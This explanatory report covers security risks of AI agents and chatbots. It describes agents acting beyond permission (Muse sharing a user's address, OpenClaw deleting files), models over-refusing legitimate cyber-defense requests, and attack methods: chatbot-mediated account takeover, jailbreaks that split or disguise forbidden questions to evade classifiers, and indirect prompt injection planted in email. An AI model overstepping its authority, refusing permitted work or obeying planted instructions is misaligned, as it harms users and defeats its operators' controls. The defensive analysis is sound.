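# Security risks of deployed language systems and what human-centered design does about them

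## Language systems, their attackers and human-centered design

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A company turns a model into a product by adding instructions, stored data, an interface and often tools. The product is a language system, such as the support chatbot on a shop's website or an assistant that summarises email. A language system that can also act through its tools, for example by sending a message, editing a file or paying a bill, is an agent. The Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026) that a chatbot can help someone draft an email, while an agent could in theory receive the message, work out a reply and send it.

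Language systems have a security problem that most older software handles better. Programmers ordinarily keep commands separate from data, so a bank's computer does not treat a sentence typed into the "reference" box of a transfer as a command. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it processes as text, and it has learned to follow instructions that appear in text. An attacker may therefore need no code, only ordinary sentences placed where the model will read them. Adversarial input is text or other content created to make a language system do something its operator or user does not want.

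Much of the protection against attacks on language systems depends on people. Somebody has to decide what an agent may open, or notice that a payment looks odd. Human-centered design is relevant here because it starts from the people a product affects, involves them throughout, and tests and revises the product with them.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose the owner of a small bakery tells her email agent to find the plumber's latest invoice and pay it.

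Before the user types anything, the model's input already contains instructions from the operator, the company that runs the product. These set out the agent's role, its tools and what it must not do. Her message is added after them. The input doesn't yet include any of her emails, so the model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format, to request a search of her mail. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, recognises the format, runs the search and pastes the results into the model's input. The input now includes three emails, one from the plumber and two from people she may never have met. The model takes an amount and an account number from these emails and writes a second tool call to make a payment. The harness may carry it out at once, check it against a rule, or show her an approval prompt, which asks her to allow or refuse the action. Finally, the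 model writes her a sentence saying that the bill is paid.

The model wrote the payment call in response to one long text with at least four authors: the operator, the baker, the plumber and whoever sent the other emails. Each of them could have influenced the call.

| Part of the system | Who can write to it | What an attacker could steal, change or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Operator instructions | The operator, or someone who breaks into its systems | Steal confidential rules; change the agent's behavior for every user at once |
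| User message | The user, or anyone holding her unlocked phone | Change the system's conduct so that it breaks the operator's rules |
| Retrieved content | Anyone who can email her, share a document or publish a web page | Steal private mail; change the payee; stop the task with junk results |
| Memory of earlier tasks | The agent, out of anything it has read | Change later tasks, long after the original text has gone |
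| Model output | The model, under the influence of everything above | Change what the user believes has happened |
| Tool call and result | The model writes the call; the tool's provider controls the result | Steal files, change accounts, stop a service |

Stealing, changing and stopping are plain names for what security engineers call breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Meta lists close equivalents for agents: an attacker takes private data, forces the agent to act on the user's behalf, or disrupts the system.

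The memory row is easy to underrate. An agent that stores corrupt information can carry a flawed premise forward indefinitely, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body on AI safety and security. The Forum also singles out tools, because a compromised tool can run malicious code and, since its output goes straight into the model's input, feed the model malicious instructions. It therefore matters a good deal who can add tools. The baker has no administrator to control this, but in the business versions of ChatGPT, only workspace owners and administrators can add a custom app of this kind, and each employee must then link an account before using it, according to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*.

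Some developers train their models to rank instructions, so that the operator's text outweighs a stranger's. This training makes the right choice more likely but does not guarantee it. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes the model and its harness, which fail probabilistically and in ways that are hard to predict, from access to files, networks and tools, which suits conventional controls that either allow or block an action. The damage from the same mistake depends on the agent's access. A malicious email might achieve little against an agent with a few narrow permissions, but empty a company's file store through an agent with broad access and saved passwords.

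### Attackers and accidents

Security, in the strict sense, concerns an adversary. Engineers write down their assumptions about that adversary in a threat model, a statement of what they want to protect, from whom, and what the attacker can do. In one threat model for the baker's agent, they might want to protect her money and correspondence from a fraudster who knows her email address and can send her any message, but cannot log in to her account and never sees the agent's screen. In another, the attacker might be the baker herself, trying to talk the agent into something the operator forbids. A defense against one attacker may do nothing about the other. Identity checks at login, for instance, do not stop a fraudster who only sends email.

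OpenAI gives an example of indirect prompt injection. A user gives an agent access to their email for some task. An attacker's message in the same inbox contains misinformation that leads the agent to look for bank statements and share them with the attacker.

Agents also do harm without an attacker when they overreach, meaning that they take actions beyond the task the user set. Muse, a personal agent from Meta, gave a user's address to a seller on Facebook Marketplace without permission, according to The Indian Express' *Inside Mark Zuckerberg’s decision to pull the trigger on Meta’s AI agent*. Two unnamed people told its reporters that Muse had also changed a user's password without permission in tests before the launch. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works at Meta, posted that OpenClaw, an agent from another maker, had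 deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email.

Accidents happen at random, while attackers look for failures to exploit, so the two should be considered separately even though the harm can look identical to the victim. Suppose an agent misreads one invoice in ten thousand and pays the wrong account. A baker who pays one invoice a week would wait about 190 years, on average, for that to happen. A fraudster who works out which wording causes the misreading can send it to every bakery in the country in an afternoon. The error rate that engineers measured on ordinary invoices is therefore almost useless for predicting what the fraudster will achieve.

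Accidents and attacks are not cleanly separate, though. A dishonest seller who learned what sort of question draws out an address could cause Muse's accident on purpose. Some remedies also work against both, since an agent with no access to the payment account cannot misuse it for any reason. The Frontier Model Forum concentrates on attacks but makes the same allowance for accidental harm. It sets aside the separate problem of criminals who use their own agents to break into other people's systems.

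### The people involved

The developer trains the model and decides what it should refuse. The operator builds it into a product, writes the instructions and chooses the tools. A single company does both jobs for the large consumer agents, but a hospital or a shop usually operates a product built on someone else's model. The user gives the system its tasks. In most threat models the user is the person to protect, but in a jailbreak the user is the adversary, who types input meant to make the system break its own rules. A designer who wants to serve users therefore has to distinguish between these two cases.

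Domain experts know the field in which a system operates, whether or not they use the system themselves. A nurse knows which line of a patient's notes the next shift will act on without rereading, and a fraud investigator knows what a forged invoice usually gets wrong. Developers rarely know such things, so it is hard for them to guess what an attacker would most want to alter.

A language system can also affect people who never use it. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call them indirect stakeholders in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*. Their example is a system that helps doctors write clinical notes, which also affects patients, their families, insurers and hospital administrators. The researchers admit that listing everyone affected can seem intractable, and they propose that designers start with the people the system is most likely to harm and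 those whom design decisions tend to leave out. For an email agent, the obvious indirect stakeholders are the people who have written to the user, because their messages are in the inbox and nobody asked the senders whether an agent could read them.

The Frontier Model Forum spreads responsibility across developers, operators, tool providers, outside services and users, and notes that a failure can do more damage when a user has granted more trust and permissions. That description is clearly right, but dividing the work this way is less comfortable because, as Ziems and colleagues point out, most end users have little control or influence over how these technologies are made. The baker can choose among the settings on her screen, but someone else decided which settings to offer, what to call them and which to make the default.

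### Dots and Muse

Two products brought agents of this sort to a mass market in the autumn of 2026.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on September 8. *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that people message much like a friend, and that can open a browser, fill out forms, send email, shop and negotiate for them. It keeps working after the user closes the app. Each Muse runs on its own isolated virtual machine in Meta's data centers. The machine also stores the data and credentials for the services a person connects. A separate agent, Sentinel, runs alongside Muse and inspects what it is about to do. According to Axios, Muse can propose an action, and Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user. People can let Muse read their mail without letting it send any, and can limit a permission to one task, one transaction or a period of time.

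Meta also says that Muse can use a password without seeing it. This protection covers one cell of the table above but not the next. A hijacked agent cannot reveal a password that never reached the model, but it can still do whatever Sentinel allows inside the account that the password unlocks. Finding out how often Sentinel stops a determined attacker requires measurement, not just a description of the design.

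OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, at first only for subscribers on a $100 monthly plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on December 2 the company opened them to the $20 plan and to the United Kingdom, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Like Muse, a Dot can browse, send email and make purchases, depending on the accounts its user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists similar protections: a separate computer for each Dot, rules that the user writes, and a second check before the agent acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices, without being asked, that a television its owner bought a few weeks earlier now costs $300 less. It reads the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the owner approves. An agent that finds its own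 tasks in this way also chooses what it reads, including much that strangers wrote.

Agents read from a growing number of places where strangers can write. Dots can draw on more than 10,000 plugins, including Gmail, Slack and Google Drive, according to iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers*. They can now sign in to websites through password managers (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*), and OpenAI plans to give them their own email addresses. Users can now see what their Dot is doing and stop it, but they have less control over its memory. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that a user cannot delete individual memories and must delete the whole Dot to clear the context it has retained. That is the only remedy for someone who suspects that the Dot has retained a malicious message. Muse users can at least tell their agent to forget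 a particular thing.

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that about a quarter of users engage with it every day (Asianet Newsable, *Meta’s Muse Hits Over 10M Users Since Launch*) and that shopping is the most common use (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). The research firm Sensor Tower, cited in The Indian Express, has lower estimates of 6.6 million downloads and 1.8 million daily users, though the download count would miss people who reach Muse through WhatsApp or the web. Both sets of figures put the daily share at roughly a quarter. Meta's figures imply about 2.5 million daily users, so a flaw that hurt one in 100,000 of them each day would hurt 25 people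 daily. OpenAI has not given a comparable number for Dots, but ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers.

Competition reportedly shaped at least one of these launches. According to The Indian Express, three people with knowledge of an August meeting told reporters that Zuckerberg declared Muse ready despite safety concerns because a startup's rival agent was taking off. A Meta spokesperson disputed that motive and said the company had delayed Muse for several months to get it right.

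### Designing for people and designing with them

The usual reference for human-centered design is ISO 9241-210, an international standard published in 2010 and revised in 2019. It sets out four activities. Designers study the context in which people will use the product, state what those people need, produce a design, and evaluate it against those needs. If the evaluation reveals a problem, they go back to the activity that went wrong and repeat the process from there. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers people who don't use the product but are affected by it.

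For the baker's agent, the cycle might start with a designer spending some mornings in bakeries. The designer learns that owners pay bills on a phone, at five o'clock, between batches, and that an employee often shares the mailbox. The owner therefore needs to see at a glance that a supplier's account number has changed since the last payment. The designer mocks up a payment screen that shows the old and new numbers side by side. Ten owners then use it to work through a pile of invoices, one of which has a fraudster's account number. If only three catch it, the screen has failed, even if it looked clear in the office.

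Ziems and colleagues list four principles from the Interaction Design Foundation, a design-education organization. Designers should center real people and their needs, solve the core problem, treat everything as part of an interconnected system, and refine prototypes repeatedly. Security work most often neglects the second principle, because it is easy to mistake a missing warning for the core problem. The baker's problem is that her money can go to a thief. A better warning could address this, as could an agent that can pay only the accounts she has paid before.

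In human-centered design, as Ziems and colleagues describe it, users and other stakeholders have a central part at every stage. They contrast this with work that considers general user needs, such as transparency, in only a small part of the process. That is roughly the difference between designing with people and designing for them. A team designing for bakers studies them, draws conclusions and builds, while a team designing with bakers lets them help decide what the problem is and reject a solution. Designing for people is cheaper and often good enough, but the team can ask only about things it has already thought of. In *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop*, a survey of language technology that learns from human feedback, Wang, Choi and colleagues (2021) observed that users often reveal design details that developers had overlooked. The systems in that survey were designed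 more to improve accuracy and usability than security, so it supports the general point but leaves open whether users are equally good at spotting threats.

The Dots rollout falls somewhere between the two. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters it had worked with its $100 subscribers, whom it called "really eager early adopters", to make the product more reliable before offering it more widely. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had earlier told Ortiz that a limited release would help the company learn how people use the feature. This is evaluation with real people, and more than many products get. But people who pay $100 a month to try a new agent probably know more about its failings, and forgive more of them, than later users do. Later users may therefore be confused by a permission screen that suited the early adopters.

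The standard design cycle also overlooks attackers. The people designers observe and interview all want the product to work, and fraudsters don't volunteer for studies. For human-centered design to help with security, the team has to account for adversaries by using a threat model when it studies the context and staged attacks when it evaluates the design. The forged invoice in the bakers' pile is a small example of this.

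### How security came to study its users

The idea that protection must suit the people who use it is about as old as computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles. One was least privilege, which means that a program or a person gets only the access that the current task needs. Another was "psychological acceptability", which means that an interface should be easy enough for people to routinely apply the protection correctly, and should match their own picture of what they are trying to protect. Engineers readily adopted least privilege, but experiments on psychological acceptability were rare before the 1990s.

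In a famous study, *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt* (1999), Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email with PGP 5.0, a program whose graphical interface was attractive by the standards of the day. Four succeeded. Three accidentally sent the secret message unencrypted, and seven at some point encrypted messages with their own keys instead of the recipients', so the recipients could not have read them. Twelve is a small sample, but it is enough to reveal a failure this common. Whitten and Tygar argued that ordinary usability standards were wrong for security software because people want to send email, and security is at best their second concern. Mistakes may also be impossible to undo, since a secret can't be recalled once it has been sent. Both points also apply to people who give an agent access to their mailbox.

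In the same year Anne Adams and Angela Sasse published *Users Are Not the Enemy*, which drew on 139 questionnaire responses and 30 interviews about passwords at work. Security departments tended to regard employees as careless. Adams and Sasse found that employees had too many passwords, had to change them too often, and knew little about the threats because nobody had told them. Writing a password down was a sensible way to get their work done under rules that required people to remember too much. The evidence was self-reported, and employees have reasons to describe their own lapses kindly, but the finding still moved part of the blame from the user to the design.

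When Meta launched Muse, its executives told Axios that people who must approve every small action may begin to approve by reflex, which can undermine the safety that approval requests are meant to provide.

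## Attacks by the person using the system

Many attacks come through the chat box, from a person the system treats as an ordinary user. An approval prompt could let the baker refuse a payment triggered by a stranger's email, but it offers no protection when the attacker is the one answering it.

Some of these attackers use a jailbreak to get content that the system's rules forbid, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Others want the system to take an action that they are not authorized to take themselves, such as issuing a refund or setting a new password for somebody else's account. Defenders have more ways to stop an action, because it has to pass through ordinary software that can check who is asking. Forbidden text is harmful once the attacker has it, so a defense has to recognize it from the words alone.

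### The Instagram takeovers of 2026

Meta had good reasons to automate account recovery. A security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) said that people locked out of valuable Instagram accounts faced weeks of back-and-forth with an automated ticket system. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) credited AI with making recovery faster and reported that the company's relative success rate in recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the United States and Canada. In March 2026, Meta began a worldwide rollout of a support assistant that would resolve account problems "from start to finish", reset passwords and typically reply in under five seconds (Meta, 2026).

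In videos that hackers shared on Telegram, the attacker first connects through a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear near the victim's home. This avoids the automatic checks that an unfamiliar location can trigger. The attacker then opens a chat with the assistant, gives the victim's username and asks it to link a new email address, which the attacker controls. The assistant sends a code to that address, and the attacker types it into the chat, gets a button for resetting the password, and takes the account. The code proved only that the attacker could read mail sent to the new address, though it may have looked like an identity check. The request quoted in 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* is a few polite sentences in plain English, with no trick in the wording.

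The hijacked accounts included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a resale value of more than half a million dollars. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human, but Jane Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, told Reuters, in a report carried by Inside Retail, that she got her account back in five to ten minutes.

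Meta discovered the attacks on May 31 and turned the tool off the same day. Its entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. That averages about 450 accounts a day over 45 days. People may have known about the weakness earlier, since Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) cites 404 Media's reporting that Telegram users had discussed it since March.

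Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains the fault. People locked out of Instagram could ask the tool to email them a password reset link. The system did not properly check that the address they gave matched the one on the account, so it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the owner. Anyone who took over an account this way could read its direct messages and see the owner's contact details and date of birth. Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026), sent to users, says attackers may also have reached connected Facebook and Threads accounts.

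Meta calls its count an upper bound. It included people whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had not turned on two-factor authentication, and whose accounts someone had probably entered. In some cases, that person may have been the rightful owner, using the tool as intended. Some press reports, including This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, nevertheless treated the figure as a minimum.

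Two-factor authentication asks for a second proof at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Early reports disagreed about whether it had helped. SecurityWeek wrote that the attack got past it, and Engadget cited researchers who thought the same. But according to Meta's letter, attackers logged in only to accounts without it, and Krebs on Security reported that the hackers themselves said their method failed against protected accounts. This is probably right, since Meta and the hackers were on opposite sides and gave the same account. Meta's figure of 20,225 can't confirm it, because the count leaves out people with two-factor authentication whose passwords were reset by an attacker but who kept their accounts.

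### The confused deputy

SecurityWeek called the case a classic confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that a person with less authority tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The engineers gave it permission to write files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. That directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name any file for the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify whose authority it was using for each task.

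Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of token that identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a token for a file of their own. Only someone who already has a token for the billing records can hand one over. In the Instagram case, the equivalent would have been a reset function that accepts only a reference to the address on file, not a typed address. Even if a user had deceived the chatbot, it could have sent the link only to that address.

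David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a language model is an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The post therefore recommends safeguards outside the model and passes on a rule that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under this rule, a support assistant talking to an unidentified visitor could do only what Meta would let an unidentified visitor do.

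Meta put less of the blame on the chatbot, telling the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the failure was a bug in a separate code path. Critics blamed the decision to give a chatbot such power. In *Hacking Meta's AI Chatbot*, Schneier (2026) expected many other tactics to work, argued that they "cannot be blocked as a class", and concluded that chatbots are not trustworthy enough for this job. Brian Westnedge, of the security firm Red Sift, told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

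Meta's explanation of the immediate cause is plausible. The attackers didn't have to trick the model, and an ordinary web form with the same missing check would have let them into the same accounts. Willison (2026), a programmer who has long written about prompt injection, thought this hardly qualified as an example. Schneier's point about tactics holds for attempts to persuade a model, but not for a check that compares two email addresses. That check gives the same result however the request is phrased, and it would have blocked this class of attack completely.

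Meta's explanation is a weak defense of the design, however. If the tool functioned as intended, then Meta intended an address typed by a stranger to pass from the chat to the password system with little besides that one check to stop it, and it took about six weeks to discover that the check was failing. Checking the address on file also doesn't help people who have lost access to their old mailbox, who are among those most in need of help. They have to prove who they are by other means. SecurityWeek reported that when the assistant asked for a selfie, attackers submitted photos of the victims altered with AI tools. A system that judges such evidence faces the problem Schneier describes, because attackers can keep improving their fakes.

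Meta has not disclosed whether fraud investigators or experienced support workers reviewed the design, so we can only infer what they would have flagged. They would probably have recognized a new contact address followed within minutes by a new password as a common pattern in account theft. Meta's March announcement describes a different AI system that stopped a takeover by detecting a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. A specialist might also have asked what a code sent to a brand-new address would prove, and might have wanted a warning to the old address and a delay before the change took effect. Some victims said they received no notification. Meta had already been warned about takeovers. The New Hampshire Department of Justice (2024) had joined other attorneys general in urging it to hire more staff for takeover complaints and to invest more in prevention.

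Delaying account recovery can also harm the real owner, for example when a hijacker is messaging her friends for money. Support staff deal with both owners and hijackers, so their view on how long the delay should be would be useful.

### Refusals and filters

Account records can't show whether a question about chemistry is dangerous, so defenses against jailbreaks have to work on text. Many systems back up the model's trained refusals and the operator's instructions with a filter. The filter is usually a separate classifier, a program (often a smaller language model) that estimates how likely a text is to be forbidden. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer. A list of banned phrases would be simpler, but David C notes that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

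In February 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of the best-documented filters. It wrote a set of rules about permitted and forbidden content, used a model to generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on the examples. In its tests, the classifiers reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*.

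That design had one classifier for what the user typed and another for what the model wrote. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), also from Anthropic, describes how testers got around it. Some split a forbidden question into harmless-looking pieces and asked the model to put them together. Others had the model answer in riddles or use innocent names for chemicals, so that the output looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. The team responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the question together with the response as the model writes it.

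Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries with the old pair of classifiers and 2 in 226,000 with the exchange classifier, about half the rate. This difference is weak evidence by itself, because at the old rate testers would find about four weaknesses in 226,000 queries on average, and they would find two or fewer by chance roughly one time in five. A later version had almost the same low rate over 569,000 queries, which makes the improvement easier to believe.

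Reading whole exchanges made the filter use about 50% more computation, so the researchers split the screening into two stages. A classifier that needs little computation screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a better one, which alone can cause a refusal. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, which estimates risk from a weighted sum of numbers the main model already computes while writing. The probe is trained on averages over several neighboring words so that one odd word doesn't trigger it. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 version. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. Experts outside the bounty program had found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, with considerable effort and automated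 tools.

A successful jailbreak can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, using two jailbreaks that disguise requests. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. This difference is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy even less.

Protection varies widely between companies. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tested four leading models in July 2026 and announced the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model, and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The company's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold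 Gap* (2026), lists 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. The same search found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.

FAR.AI warned that a clean result does not certify a model as secure, and GPT-5.6 Sol soon became an example. By August, researchers had found a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The FAR.AI search also left out more resource-intensive attacks that adapt to a model's replies. In Cisco's tests of 15 models, using several turns instead of a single message raised the attack success rate from 2.74% to 24.68% against GPT-5.4 and from 2.19% to 11.16% against Claude Opus 4.5. The rate fell for three Amazon models, so single-message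 tests can underestimate or overestimate the risk from longer conversations.

A count of jailbreaks also doesn't show how serious each one is. Soon after the launch of Claude Fable 5, Amazon found that it could get the model to look for security holes by presenting the task as a request to fix code. In response, the US government restricted access to the model. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* judged the jailbreak minor because less capable models could find the same holes. The Frontier Model Forum has since drafted a scale that scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four measures: how much capability it adds, how widely it applies, how easy it is to deploy, and how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that capability matters most. The Forum is taking comments until December 21 and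 advises against relying on the draft before then.

### The cost of false alarms

Techzine reported that when Fable 5 returned after three weeks, its safety margin was wide enough to block clearly harmless uses as well. An operator can always catch more attacks by lowering a filter's threshold, but the filter then refuses more requests from honest users.

The harm that false alarms do to honest users is easy to underestimate because attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives a million messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are attacks, and its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest messages. The filter raises 990 true alarms and 9,990 false ones. If the operator suspended an account at every alarm, about 91% of the suspensions would be wrong.

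If attacks make up a share *p* of messages, and the filter flags a share *d* of attacks and a share *f* of honest messages, then the share of flagged messages that are attacks is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is small, this share depends heavily on *f*. The table keeps the detection rate *d* at 99% and takes its lower values of the false-alarm rate *f* from the two generations of Anthropic's filter.

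| Attacks per million messages | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.38% | 990 | 3,796 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 990 | 500 | 66% |
| 10 | 0.05% | 10 | 500 | 2% |

The bottom row may be more realistic for a filter against weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's newer system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, including attacks. If 0.1% of messages had been attacks of that kind, a filter that caught nearly all of them would have flagged more than 0.05% of traffic.

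It is tolerable for most alarms to be false if an alarm has mild consequences. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-stage filter whose low-compute first stage sent around 10% of traffic to the second. Most of that traffic must have been harmless, but the only consequence was a further check.

False alarms most affect people whose honest work resembles an attack. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests to language models from a competition in which students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests about making systems harder to attack and 34.3% of those about analyzing malware. They refused none of the requests about reading logs, which involves little alarming vocabulary. Words such as "exploit"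 or "payload" made a refusal 2.72 times as likely, even when the students had explained that they were defenders. That explanation is of limited use to a model because an attacker can give it too.

### Measuring security and usefulness together

A system that refuses everything gets a perfect score on security tests that contain only attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes D-SEC, a framework that models attackers and honest users separately. It also scores whole sessions instead of single messages, because attackers learn from each failure. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts.

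D-SEC gives a defense the score

V = (1 − λ)Q + λR.

Q stands for security, for example the share of attackers who never succeed, and R for usefulness, for example the share of honest sessions that run without a block. The developer chooses λ, between 0 and 1, to set how much usefulness counts. With λ at 0.5, a system that blocks everything scores 0.5, and so does one that never blocks an honest user but that every attacker can beat. A filter that stops 80% of attackers and leaves 95% of honest sessions alone scores 0.875. The formula makes the trade-off explicit, but users still have to live with the refusals that result from the developer's choice of λ.

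The researchers collected data on attackers from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. An attack succeeds only if the player gets the password, so nobody has to judge whether it worked. In October and early November 2024, 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. The researchers randomly assigned the models and tasks, as well as the order of defenses at the middle levels. To represent honest users, they used 1,000 everyday prompts and another 60 that they wrote to resemble attacks.

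Some defenses made the system less useful without blocking anything. Adding a long set of security instructions to the model's input made its answers to ordinary prompts considerably shorter and changed their content. Even a brief warning had a small effect. Length is a crude measure of quality, and some users would welcome shorter answers, but an operator who counted only refusals would not have noticed the change.

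Combining defenses helped because they caught different attacks. The researchers compared a check for telltale words, a second model acting as judge, and the long security instructions. All three stopped the same attack only 14.5% of the time. Among players who reached a level that used all three, 2.9% beat it with a general chatbot and a little over 6% with chatbots restricted to a narrower task. Restriction had seemed to help overall. With GPT-4, players solved an average of 1.73 levels against the general chatbot but 1.28 against one that only summarized text. Players may have done better against the restricted chatbots at the last level because of who got that far, since they had to beat every other level first.

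These results come from models that are now old, and from researchers at Lakera, a company that sells protection against such attacks. The researchers caution that they put more work into some defenses than others, so the game's results cannot be used to rank the methods.

Pfister and colleagues also tested a defense that ends the session after a set number of blocked messages. With a limit of three, it stopped 75% of the attacks that had got past all the other defenses. This limit would rarely affect most honest users. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of a user's messages at random, about one session in a thousand would reach three blocks within twenty messages. But the limit would shut out about 45% of student defenders within twenty messages at the 12.2% refusal rate that Campbell found among them.

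## Attacks hidden in what the system reads

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in content that the system later reads for a legitimate user with an honest request. Ending a session after three blocked messages doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker never opens a session.

Suppose a fraudster sends the baker an email that looks like a trade newsletter, with a few sentences partway down that give a new account number for payments to her plumber. She never opens the email. A week later, she asks her agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice. The agent searches for the plumber's name and finds both the invoice and the newsletter, so the model reads both. It treats the account change as an instruction and writes a payment call with the fraudster's account number. Unless another check blocks the payment, the harness makes it.

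### One sequence of tokens

A model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or part of a word. The operator's instructions, the baker's request and the newsletter all reach it in a single sequence. Developers mark the parts with separators, which help a trained model rank its instructions. But separators only change which continuations are likely, as all other tokens do, and nothing in the model enforces the boundaries they mark.

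In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the vulnerability to this lack of isolation between inputs that deserve different levels of trust. They explain it partly by attention, the calculation that sets how much each earlier token counts when the model produces the next one. Planted text that draws more attention leaves less for the operator's instructions. In 23 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed, researchers wrote such text by hand, had a model write it, or disguised it in an unusual format. The other 14 used automated search. Most of the attacks were also hard for a person to see, because the researchers buried the text in a long document, encoded it, or put it in an innocent-looking image.

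### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Simon Willison named prompt injection in 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that accept commands in a language called SQL. A careless programmer might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, for example to look up a customer by name. If the visitor types a quotation mark and then a command, the quotation mark can end the name early, and the database runs the visitor's command.

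Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query. The program sends the command with an empty slot in it, and the database works out the command's structure before it fills the slot with the visitor's text. The database can then treat whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

Both attacks make a stranger's text work as a command, but a language model has no equivalent of the slot. SQL's grammar defines exactly where a name ends, whereas a model has only learned tendencies about which text to follow, and those tendencies apply to everything it reads. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned against treating the two attacks as alike, which may lead engineers to expect a similar fix.

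The comparison also fails because an agent often has to act on what it reads, while a database never needs to obey a customer's name. If the baker asks her agent to deal with the landlord's email, the landlord's instructions are the task. Wang, Li and colleagues found that many defenses look effective because the usual tests contain few such tasks, so a defense loses little by ignoring outside content altogether. They tested eight defenses on tasks that depended on outside content. None was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and some used up to three times as much computation as an unprotected agent.

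### Where attackers can plant text

Email is the easiest place to start an attack, because anyone with the address can send a message. A web attack requires the agent to visit the right page, but the attacker doesn't need to own the site. A product review or a comment on a respectable site may be enough.

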